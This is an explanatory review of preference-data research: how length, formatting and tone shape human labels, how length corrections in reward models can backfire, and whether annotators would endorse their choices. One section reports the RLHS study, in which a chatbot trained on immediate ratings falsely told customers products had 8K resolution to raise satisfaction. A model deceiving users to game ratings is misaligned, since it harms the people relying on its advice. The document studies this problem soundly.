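In the WebGPT data, always picking the longer answer matches 55.7% of the labels, while Singhal and colleagues' reward model matches 61.5%. Length alone therefore achieves about half of the model's improvement over chance (5.7 of 11.5 points). But that was one small model, and if a better one reached 70% on the same labels, length's share would fall to 29%. Nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach, which depends partly on how often annotators contradict themselves.

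These shares also don't divide the signal into parts that add up to 100%. Suppose presentation and content each add an independent amount to the difference in score between two answers, and both amounts follow the same normal distribution. When preferences are weak, the gain over chance is proportional to the typical size of the part of that difference a predictor uses. The sum of the two amounts is typically $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as either one alone, so presentation alone would reach $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, of the full gain, and so would content alone.

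### Readable features in seven datasets

Studies of presentation usually start with a feature that the researchers already suspect, such as length. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead let a program find the features. It works in four steps:

1. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning and style. The program subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's.
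2. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four per pair. This restriction encourages each feature to represent one recognisable difference. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it.
3. GPT-5 looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.
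4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the labels when the difference in word count is held constant.

To see how much of the signal the features carry, the researchers compared them with a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. They scored both predictors by AUC. Given one pair that answer A won and another that answer B won, the AUC is the probability that the predictor rates A more likely to win in the first pair than in the second. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect prediction scores 1.

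| Dataset | Reward model | Readable features | Share of the reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is high for about four features per pair. But it covers only these five of the seven datasets, and it hides the poor result on HH-RLHF. The features may do poorly there partly because they describe the answers without the prompt. When the researchers let full embeddings of the prompt and answer interact, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

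Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness might dominate those labels. The shares therefore apply to more subjective English conversations.

The 67% isn't the share due to presentation, because many of the features are content. The strongest features in each dataset are a mixture:

- *Arena votes.* Refusing the request lowers an answer's win rate by 31 points, while headings, lists and bold text raise it by 19. (A difference of 19 points means that the formatted answer wins about 59.5% of the time and its rival 40.5%.)
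- *Community Alignment.* Prose instead of lists costs 48 points, the largest effect in the dataset. Direct, practical suggestions add 36 and an emphasis on sustainability costs 34.
- *PRISM.* An informative answer, as opposed to a refusal or a brief acknowledgement, gains 44 points. A neutral, formal tone gains only 9.
- *HH-RLHF.* Complying with violent or illegal requests costs 14 points, as does deflecting a question or expressing uncertainty. A polite closing question such as "Anything else?" gains 8.
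- *Reddit.* Concise, direct advice gains 31 points and slang gains 7. These labels come from upvotes on comments by other users.

The two remaining datasets are PKU-SafeRLHF, where complying with harmful requests has the largest effect, and Tulu 3, where fluent language has the largest effect. Responses without headings, bold or lists lose 13 points in Tulu 3. The researchers don't say who labelled either dataset, so these results may not reflect human preferences.

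The same tone can also have opposite effects in different datasets. Arena voters favour an informal tone, while PRISM participants dislike it. If informal answers won 60% of pairs in one dataset and 40% in another of equal size, a developer who combined the two would find no overall effect of tone, even though it helped to predict the labels in each.

### Why a predictive share is not a causal share

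Movva and colleagues warn that they can't be sure their features affect annotators' choices, and their sustainability result shows why. About three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the 34-point penalty. The researchers looked at the pairs and found that the losing answers often brought up sustainability when the user hadn't asked about it. For example, one user wanted help building a website and received advice about renewable-energy hosting. Annotators seem to have rejected these answers because they were irrelevant, rather than because they mentioned sustainability.

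Even the direction of the length preference can differ between datasets. Longer answers won slightly more often in WebGPT, but people usually chose the shorter version in the counterfactual pairs, which used different prompts and annotators.

For lists, the counterfactual pairs show an effect in the same direction as the labels, and some Community Alignment annotators gave formatting as their reason. One wrote that a list made a cycling route easier to read and understand. Of 5,000 written explanations, 60.4% mentioned at least one feature active in the pair being explained, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This suggests that the program often finds features that annotators noticed. It is weaker evidence that those features caused their choices, because people can also write convincing explanations for choices they never made.

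Knowing the size of a presentation effect isn't enough to work out what share of labels it changes. A list, like screen position, matters most when two answers are otherwise close, so the number of labels that lists change depends on how many pairs are close as well as on how much people like lists.

### What reward models lose when developers remove length

Removing length sometimes reduces accuracy a lot, but the loss depends heavily on the method. Balancing the WebGPT pairs by length lowered the accuracy of Singhal and colleagues' reward model by 8.9 points, or 77% of its gain over chance. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 attempts to correct biases in preference learning. In one of them, Bu and colleagues (2025) applied the same balancing method to the same dataset, and accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. That would be 28% of the gain over chance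 if their uncorrected model was about as accurate as Singhal and colleagues'.

Length probably doesn't explain all of the larger loss. When Singhal and colleagues also balanced RLCD, a synthetic dataset, by length, the correlation between length and reward barely changed (from 0.67 to 0.62), but accuracy fell by 6.9 points. Most of that loss must have had another cause, most likely the smaller training set.

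Bu and colleagues also found that correcting for length makes reward models much less accurate on prompts that call for a long answer. They tested balancing and a method called ODIN, in which the reward model produces two scores. Developers train one score to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, then discard the first. Both methods weakened the link between length and reward, but they more than doubled the reward model's error rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

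A chatbot trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers of 125 tokens on average, down from 198 before this training. GPT-4o compared its answers with those of a chatbot trained with an uncorrected reward model, preferring the balanced chatbot's in 25% of comparisons and the uncorrected chatbot's in 45%. Bu and colleagues then kept the length score but let its weight depend on the prompt. The chatbot trained this way won 37% of comparisons against the uncorrected one and lost 28%, with answers that were still somewhat shorter (228 tokens against 261). That suggests the main problem was treating length the same way for every prompt, although each result comes from one training run and an AI judge.

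In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a more flexible correction on HH-RLHF. They first trained an ordinary reward model, then fitted a small network to predict its scores from length alone. Finally, they trained the reward model to match the human labels while making its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. The predicted scores rose steeply with length for short answers, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. Subtracting a fixed amount per word would miss this pattern.

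The chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of the researchers' test pairs. The correction lowered accuracy on those pairs, raised it on the rest, and slightly lowered it overall. The researchers argue that the model had only stopped using a shortcut, which is plausible, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of what changed. As a hypothetical example, if accuracy fell from 80% to 72% on the pairs where the longer answer was chosen and rose from 50% to 60% on the other 42%, overall accuracy would drop by only 0.4 points, but the model's choice would change on at least 8.8% of all pairs. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the longer answers won because they were more informative.

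Removing presentation can also raise accuracy if the test measures something other than agreement with annotators. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) trained reward models on human labels from HelpSteer3. It used simple rules to neutralise the formatting, wordiness and tone of each chosen answer while keeping its main content. If this greatly changed the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers, the pair got less weight in training.

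The researchers then tested the models on RM-Bench, which includes hard pairs where the worse answer has the more attractive style. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. The smaller model still did no better than chance, but it no longer favored the more attractive style. The researchers tested only on benchmarks, so the results don't show how much accuracy the models lost on HelpSteer3's own labels. The method could also give less weight to pairs where annotators chose a list because it was more useful.

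Human evaluations offer some evidence that correcting for length can help. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF alongside a small second model that absorbed the effect of length, then discarded the second model. People preferred the resulting chatbot to one trained without the correction in 57.5% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, even though its answers were shorter.

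### How correcting length can change another feature

A reward model corrected for length bias can pass every test for that bias and still produce a worse chatbot. Lamparth and colleagues call one cause "reward bias substitution", in which the correction stops training from exploiting one feature, but training then exploits a correlated feature more.

A simplified case shows the mechanism. Suppose a reward model gives weight $w_L$ to length and $w_C$ to confident wording, each measured in standard deviations. In the starting chatbot's answers, the two features are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$. With drift penalty $\tau$, training to the optimum moves their averages by

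$$\Delta_L = \frac{w_L + \rho\, w_C}{\tau}, \qquad \Delta_C = \frac{w_C + \rho\, w_L}{\tau}.$$

Hedges add words, so confident answers may tend to be shorter. Let $\rho = -0.5$, both weights be 0.5 and $\tau = 1$. Training then raises length and confidence by 0.25 each. If the developer sets the weight on length to zero, training instead lowers length by 0.25 and raises confidence by 0.5. The increase in confidence doubles, though its weight is unchanged, because the reward for length no longer offsets part of it.

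With $\rho = +0.5$, the same correction would reduce the shift in confidence from 0.75 to 0.5. The outcome therefore depends on the chatbot as well as on the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even if the reward model, the correction and the test answers stay fixed, the correction can succeed, shift the problem to another feature, or remove something useful, depending on the starting chatbot. Every score on the test answers is the same in all three cases, so even an evaluator who knew the true quality of each test answer couldn't distinguish them. Developers therefore also have to compare answers from chatbots trained with and without the correction.

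The researchers looked for substitution in a real training run. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, subtracted a penalty for each token, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

| | Before training | No length penalty | Moderate penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
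| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the strong penalty, answers became shorter and multiple-choice accuracy didn't drop. But the chatbot got far more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence, and its stated confidence became a worse predictor of which answers were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

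The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence that training exploited confidence instead of length. The gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy widened by 19 points, 15 of them from falling accuracy and only 4 from rising confidence. The researchers didn't check whether confident wording earned higher scores during training, and they didn't count refusals. The strong penalty may have damaged the chatbot's answers in some other way. Results also varied widely across seeds, with a 95% interval for trivia accuracy of 29% to 52%.

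They also retested two published corrections by having five reward models each choose the best of 64 answers to a prompt. The first, by Huang and colleagues (2025), estimates how a reward model's scores vary with length and subtracts that trend. It reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together. But choosing the best answer only requires comparing answers to the *same* prompt, and among those the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For one reward model, the accuracy of the chosen answers to maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

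The second correction, by Fein and colleagues (2026), removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. On general instructions, it weakened the correlation with length within prompts for all five models. An AI judge preferred the answers chosen after the correction for four models and those chosen before it for the fifth. Length corrections can therefore work, but a low overall correlation with length doesn't show that a correction has worked.

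None of the 30 works in the review measured enough to rule out substitution. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the retest. Another twelve found better quality after training but didn't check a stated set of other features, and the remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the trained chatbot's quality. Ruling out substitution is a demanding standard, since a developer can never check every feature. A correction that improves overall quality may be worth using even if confidence shifts a little.

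### What the evidence supports for each dataset

The published figures from Movva and colleagues allow a rough minimum for prediction. Suppose a feature distinguishes the two answers in a share $p$ of pairs and changes the win rate by $d$. If the answers are in random order, a predictor that uses only the presence of this feature has

$$\text{AUC} = 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,d\,(2-p).$$

The table applies this formula to one clear formatting or tone feature per dataset and divides the result by the reward model's gain.

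| Dataset | Feature | Pairs that differ | Change in win rate | Share of the reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | Headings, lists and bold | 45% | 19 points | 31% |
| Community Alignment | Lists instead of prose | 16% | 48 points | 26% |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | 11% | 14 points | 5% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | 10% | 9 points | 4% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | 10% | 7 points | 2% |

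All presentation features together must predict at least as well as any one of them, so these are approximate lower bounds on what presentation can predict. They are only approximate because the win rates come from a regression that holds length constant, while the formula treats each feature as present or absent. Formatting clearly carries a substantial part of the predictable signal in the Arena votes and Community Alignment. For the other three datasets, the bounds are too low to be very informative.

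Length is a strong predictor too. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Findeis and colleagues (2025) in which a language model following a rule of preferring longer answers matched 57.1% of the human labels in Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. Based on these figures and the 58% in HH-RLHF, length would account for about 33% of the reward model's gain in Arena, 35% in PRISM and 28% in HH-RLHF. These percentages are approximate because the studies used different selections of pairs. They also aren't lower bounds on presentation's share, because length predicts labels partly through the information that longer answers contain.

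No comparable upper bound is available for presentation's share of the preference signal. Strong content features don't reduce how much presentation could predict, because both can predict the same labels. On HH-RLHF, the readable features don't account for 70% of the reward model's gain, and nobody has shown whether that 70% is content or presentation.

Most of the evidence on removing presentation features concerns length. On WebGPT, balancing the data by length removed between roughly 28% and 77% of the gain, though the smaller dataset probably caused part of that loss. On HH-RLHF, the correction by Zhao and colleagues changed accuracy by less than a point, according to the review. A small loss doesn't show that the original model made little use of length, because other features may have replaced it. For example, if longer answers always had more headings, removing either feature could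 leave accuracy unchanged.

A single percentage for all preference data would also depend on how developers produced the answers. In PRISM, 21 chatbots wrote the answers, so they often differ in tone and in whether they engage with the question. In Community Alignment, one chatbot wrote four answers meant to express different values, so they differ more in topic and less in style. If a developer made every answer a numbered list, list formatting would predict none of the labels, even if annotators liked lists as much as before.

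The percentage varies between annotators as well. Lists have the largest average effect in Community Alignment, but annotators disagree about them more than about any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. A reward model that learned the average preference would mispredict those annotators' choices whenever format was the deciding factor.

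## Can these labels show whether people would stand by their judgments?

Some annotators prefer lists and others prefer paragraphs. If asked to think about it, any of them might defend or reject that preference, but their labels would look the same either way. The labels alone therefore can't show endorsement stability, which is whether someone would keep a choice on reflection.

A flip is the easier result to interpret. If an annotator picks A when it is on the left but B after the answers switch sides, she probably had no settled view that A was better. One flip doesn't prove this, because she could have misclicked, or she may have a stable view that the two answers are equally good.

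A developer learns much less from a label that stays the same. Imagine an annotator who would stand by a share $s$ of her choices. A further share $d$ comes from a steady attraction to confident prose, which she would disown if she knew about it, and the remaining share $c$ is coin flips. The choices in $s$ and $d$ always repeat, while a coin flip repeats half the time. After she has made the same choice $k$ more times,

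$$P(\text{she would stand by it}) = \frac{s}{s + d + c/2^k}.$$

With $s = 0.6$ and $d = c = 0.2$, this probability is 60% before any repeat, 67% after one and 74% after five. It can never pass 75%, because repetition filters out random choices but not those driven by a preference for confident prose. Swapping the answers' positions wouldn't help, since each answer keeps its tone in either position.

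Researchers can learn more by rewriting the answers. If an annotator prefers answer A only when it sounds more certain than answer B, its tone is affecting her choice. But this doesn't show what she would think of that influence. One annotator might respond to learning that a list had swayed her by saying that she reads recipes at the stove and wants a list. Another might be annoyed to find that she had passed over the better answer.

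Annotators can't be relied on to volunteer this information. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the paper with the switched-choice experiment, Wu (2026) describes a study in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Participants picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choices by supposed differences between the stockings.

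Ordinary preference data usually contain one label per pair, from someone who never learned what influenced her. Even the four consistency tests would not show whether she would stand by her judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues add that genuine preferences tend to predict what people do. But a preference can also predict behavior when it comes from an influence the person would not endorse. In the trivia game described earlier, people usually relied on Marvin's confident answers, although they had no independent reason to think he was right.

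### A confident wrong answer, chosen twice

In an invented example, an annotator who doesn't know the physics compares two answers to the question of whether pasta takes longer to cook high in the mountains. Answer A reads, "No. Water boils at a higher temperature up there, so pasta cooks faster." Answer B reads, "I think it takes longer, because water probably boils at a lower temperature." She picks A on Monday and again on Friday, when the answers have switched sides.

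She then learns that water boils at a lower temperature where the air is thinner, and withdraws her choice. Her test–retest agreement and swap consistency on this pair are perfect, but she no longer endorses her choice. If 15 pairs in 100 were like this one and she repeated every choice, a retest would show 100% agreement even though she would stand by only 85 of her labels. Such pairs are plausible, because Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most.

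The annotator learned a fact about water from the correction, but nothing about her own reasons for choosing A. She dropped A because it was false, and she may still like a confident tone. To find out whether she endorses the influence of tone on her judgment, a researcher would need to show her two correct answers that differ only in how confident they sound, and tell her that people tend to choose the more confident one. She might reasonably keep her choice, since there is no need to hedge a correct answer.

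### When people learn how the advice turned out

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study what happens when evaluators rate a chatbot's advice after seeing its consequences. In their main example, a shopping chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features, but the customer has to ask about them. If she rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, her rating depends on her expectations of the product, which the chatbot can raise by exaggerating. Waiting until after the purchase makes her rating depend on what she actually got.

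The researchers scored each outcome. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so paying \$500 when the cheapest suitable option cost \$400 scores 0.8.

When the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while the outcome score fell below zero. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had it, when none did. The researchers also trained a chatbot on ratings that customers gave after seeing a simulated outcome. Its outcome score rose above zero, and it correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K.

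Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customers in training, so the gap between satisfaction and outcome doesn't measure how often people change their minds. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with human participants, who got better outcomes from the chatbot trained with hindsight and were more satisfied with it. This is good evidence that hindsight makes a more useful training signal in this setting, but less direct evidence about whether a person would stand by a particular judgment.

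An outcome has an advantage over an argument as a test of endorsement because the simulation generates it independently of the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot can't gain by misrepresenting it. But the customer's later rating depends on how much of the outcome she sees. If she learns only that her television has 8K, she may be content with a purchase she would regret if she knew about a cheaper one. The researchers therefore tested both limited and full information about outcomes.

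Preference labelling rarely gives annotators a reason to reconsider their judgments. An annotator who compares two answers to a stranger's question doesn't go on to buy the recommended television or follow the pasta recipe, so she doesn't learn how good the advice was unless the developer arranges a fact-check or simulates the consequences.

### People who see their own inconsistent choices

Decision researchers have long asked people to reconsider their choices. Many people violate a principle called independence. Under this principle, someone who prefers a coffee voucher to a tea voucher should also prefer a 50% chance of the coffee voucher to a 50% chance of the tea voucher, because the chance of getting nothing is the same in both gambles. The statistician Leonard Savage broke a closely related principle of his own theory, changed his choice on reflection, and said that he had corrected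 an error.

In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would change their minds as Savage had. Their 29 participants made hypothetical choices between gambles, read an argument against the pattern they had chosen, and chose again. The most common pattern still violated the principle, so Savage's change of mind was a poor guide to what others would do, although 29 people are too few for a precise estimate.

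Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, added a step that is useful for studying annotators. They first asked 110 people, mostly students, which of six rules they wanted their choices to follow. If participants picked a rule, it was used to make a choice for them, with real money at stake. They then chose between lotteries in which they were likely to break the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule and their own choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

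The researchers also included the opposite of each rule, to check that people weren't simply agreeing with whatever they were offered. Participants picked about 85% of the real rules and 10% of the opposites. A shorter online version with 500 people focused on independence.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
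| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Consistency, laboratory | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining conflicts, participants changed something in another way.)

The Consistency rule is the closest to test–retest agreement. It requires anyone who picks one lottery over another to do so every time. Of the participants who wanted to follow it, 46% broke it at least once, and when they saw the contradiction, they usually made their choices match. This suggests that many people regard their own flips as mistakes, but it doesn't show which choice was the mistake. An annotator who picked A on Monday and B on Friday could restore consistency by changing either choice.

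In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) are more sceptical. They reanalysed the original data, ran a new experiment with 451 people, and concluded that people want to follow all these rules but treat violations of only two as mistakes. One forbids circular preferences. The other requires someone who picks A from three options to still pick A over B when the third option is removed. For Consistency, they found no evidence that people see violations as mistakes.

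Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of more demanding rules even when prompted. This is plausible for independence but odd for Consistency, which is a very simple rule. The new experiment covered only the three-option rule, so the finding on Consistency presumably rests on the original data. Those data contain only seven conflicts with the opposite of Consistency, and participants changed their choices to fit the opposite in three of them. If the reanalysis used these cases as its comparison, there were too few to detect a difference.

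People may also leave a choice unchanged without endorsing it. Laboratory participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for each rule and 40% at the last, a difference that could be chance. In another version, where making their own choice instead of following a rule cost a dollar, the share rose from 33% to 65%. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute at least part of this to fatigue. An annotator who keeps her label at the end of a long session may just want to finish.

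### Is a change of mind another effect of presentation?

Any explanation has an order, length and tone. If length and confidence can win a comparison for an answer that isn't better, they might also lead people to reverse their judgment after reading a critique that isn't right. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that both main approaches to testing whether choices are mistakes involve some kind of "education" or "preaching".

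Nielsen and Rehbeck's online results show that people can revise their choices to match a rule they picked without making better judgments. People who had picked independence changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, and people who had picked the opposite rule changed theirs to fit that rule equally often. The opposite rule would have a coffee lover prefer the tea voucher once both vouchers became uncertain, which almost nobody would defend on reflection. The people who followed it had picked it themselves, so they weren't merely obeying the experimenters. But many had probably misunderstood it, since people who picked it tended to do worse on comprehension questions.

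People who revised their choices to fit independence also hadn't clearly thought harder than those who dropped the rule. The online participants took a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, which rewards stopping to think. Those with below-average scores changed their choices in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. People who changed their choices also made their first click sooner than those who dropped the rule (28 seconds compared with 41). The researchers note that a quick response can indicate a strong preference, so speed alone doesn't show carelessness. One participant reported finding the conflicting choices the hardest to make and switching them all to what the rule would pick. For that person, the rule was a tiebreaker, much as screen position can be.

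People can also accept a correction without learning from it. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) reports an experiment in which 268 participants answered questions about meals. Some gave an answer, saw an AI assistant's recommendation and could then revise their answer. Their final answers were much better than their initial ones, but they learned no more than people who received minimal feedback. Participants who received feedback with an explanation learned more than twice as much as either group. So an annotator who switches to B after a critique may have understood the error, or she may have taken the critic's word for it. Her next label on a similar pair would be better evidence of whether she understood than the switch was.

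Wu cites choice-blindness experiments in which false feedback about people's choices changed their later attitudes. When researchers secretly switched the faces that participants had picked, the switch influenced later choices, and secretly reversing participants' answers about politics shifted their voting intentions. A judgment that persists after an explanation could therefore be a lasting effect of the explanation. Wu's own experiment with chatbot answers doesn't show whether switched labels affect annotators this way.

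Reconsideration can still be useful. In the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit the real rules in 47% of conflicts and to fit the opposite rules in 20%. If the 20% approximates a general tendency to go along with any rule on the screen, compliance alone doesn't explain the other 27 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the few people who picked an opposite rule may differ from everyone else, but it shows how researchers can estimate the explanation's influence instead of assuming it has none.

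### Does a choice need endorsement at all?

One could object that an annotator's choice is already a legitimate preference. Someone can prefer a loaf of bread for its smell without approving of smell as a reason to buy it. People who use a chatbot will also read its answers with the lists and confident tone included, so a choice made that way might predict their satisfaction better than one made after a warning about formatting. Reconsidering a choice isn't neutral either. If people construct their preferences from whatever is salient, telling them about an influence only makes a different consideration salient.

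Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this view. If an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts because she weighs legitimate considerations differently as the context changes, they regard that as a weak preference which a developer can defensibly train on. They would not say the same of choices that vary with screen order or surface wording. Choices that depend on a list or a warm tone are harder to judge, because people disagree about whether these are legitimate considerations. Asking the annotators is one reasonable way to decide.

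The objection is persuasive for matters of taste. If two answers make the same correct claims and a reader enjoys one more, her enjoyment is a reason to prefer it, and asking whether she would endorse that preference adds little. The objection fails for the pasta question because the annotator was trying to pick the right answer. She made a mistake by her own standard, even if we call her choice a preference. Savage similarly held that preferences are subjective and in one sense can't be wrong, but that in a subtler sense they can be.

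The appeal to context also assumes that annotators choose in the same context as users. A user who follows wrong advice about cooking pasta eventually notices that the pasta is still hard. If developers treat labels as evidence of what helps users, the user's later judgment matters more than the annotator's first impression, even if nobody asks either of them to reflect on lists.

### A study that would measure endorsement stability

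An experiment could combine these methods. In the first session, annotators would choose between pairs of answers in random order, with a tie option. In some pairs, the more confident answer would contain a known factual error, and in others, both answers would make the same correct claims in different styles. The researchers would also ask annotators which influences ought to count, for example whether an answer formatted as a list should win when the claims are the same. Stating a standard can affect later choices, so half the annotators would answer these questions before judging and half after.

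A few days later, participants would judge the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, as in the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Each participant would see a third of the pairs unchanged, a third with the order of the answers swapped, and a third rewritten so that both answers matched in length, format and confidence. Suppose 20% of choices changed for identical pairs, 25% for swapped pairs and 40% for style-matched pairs. Compared with the identical pairs, order would then account for about 5 percentage points of additional changes and style for about 20, assuming the rewrites preserved the content.

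The researchers would disclose the change in style only after collecting both choices. If someone chose A in its original style but B once the styles matched, they could show her both choices and point out what had changed. She could keep both choices, change either, or call the pair a tie, and she would say whether the difference in style *should* have mattered. This resembles Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure and shares its advantage of confronting people with their own conflicting decisions instead of an expert's opinion. The conflict is less clear-cut than a broken rule about lotteries, because any single changed choice could be noise, so the disclosure should say that style may have influenced the person.

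Comparison groups would show how many changes come from the disclosure's content. One group would look at the pairs again without a note. Another would read a true but irrelevant note, for instance that one answer uses more words beginning with a vowel. A fourth group would receive a fact-check on the pairs with errors. Within each group that receives a note, the researchers would randomly vary its length and tone while keeping its information fixed. If the longer or more confident notes led more participants to change their judgments, the difference would estimate how much presentation affects the endorsement judgment itself.

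Two weeks later, everyone would judge the original pairs again without the notes, along with new pairs that contain the same contrasts. The new pairs would show whether participants had changed how they judge or only memorised corrections. Endorsement stability would be the share of first-session choices that participants kept both after the disclosure and in the final session. The researchers would report it separately for each kind of influence, alongside the comparison groups' results.

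The study need not be large. If 20% of choices changed after the irrelevant note and 35% after a real disclosure, about 135 independent choices per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But each person would make several choices, which aren't independent. With ten relevant pairs per person and a modest correlation of 0.1 between that person's choices, each group would need about 257 choices, or 26 people. Four groups and four rounds of judgments would require roughly 4,200 labels, which would cost about \$2,100 at the 50 cents per label in Ghafouri and colleagues' example. Preparing the rewrites and fact-checks would cost extra, and comparing shorter with longer notes would require more people.

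Wu flipped 30% of the labels in a training set, choosing either the pairs whose answers a reward model had scored closest together or those it had scored furthest apart. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, changing the smaller model's ranking on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu flipped the far-apart pairs. If the labels that annotators would withdraw are mostly on close pairs, they could do more damage than their number suggests.

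The study should also include a short interview asking participants what they were judging, because someone who takes "better" to mean "more reassuring" might stand by every choice after every disclosure.
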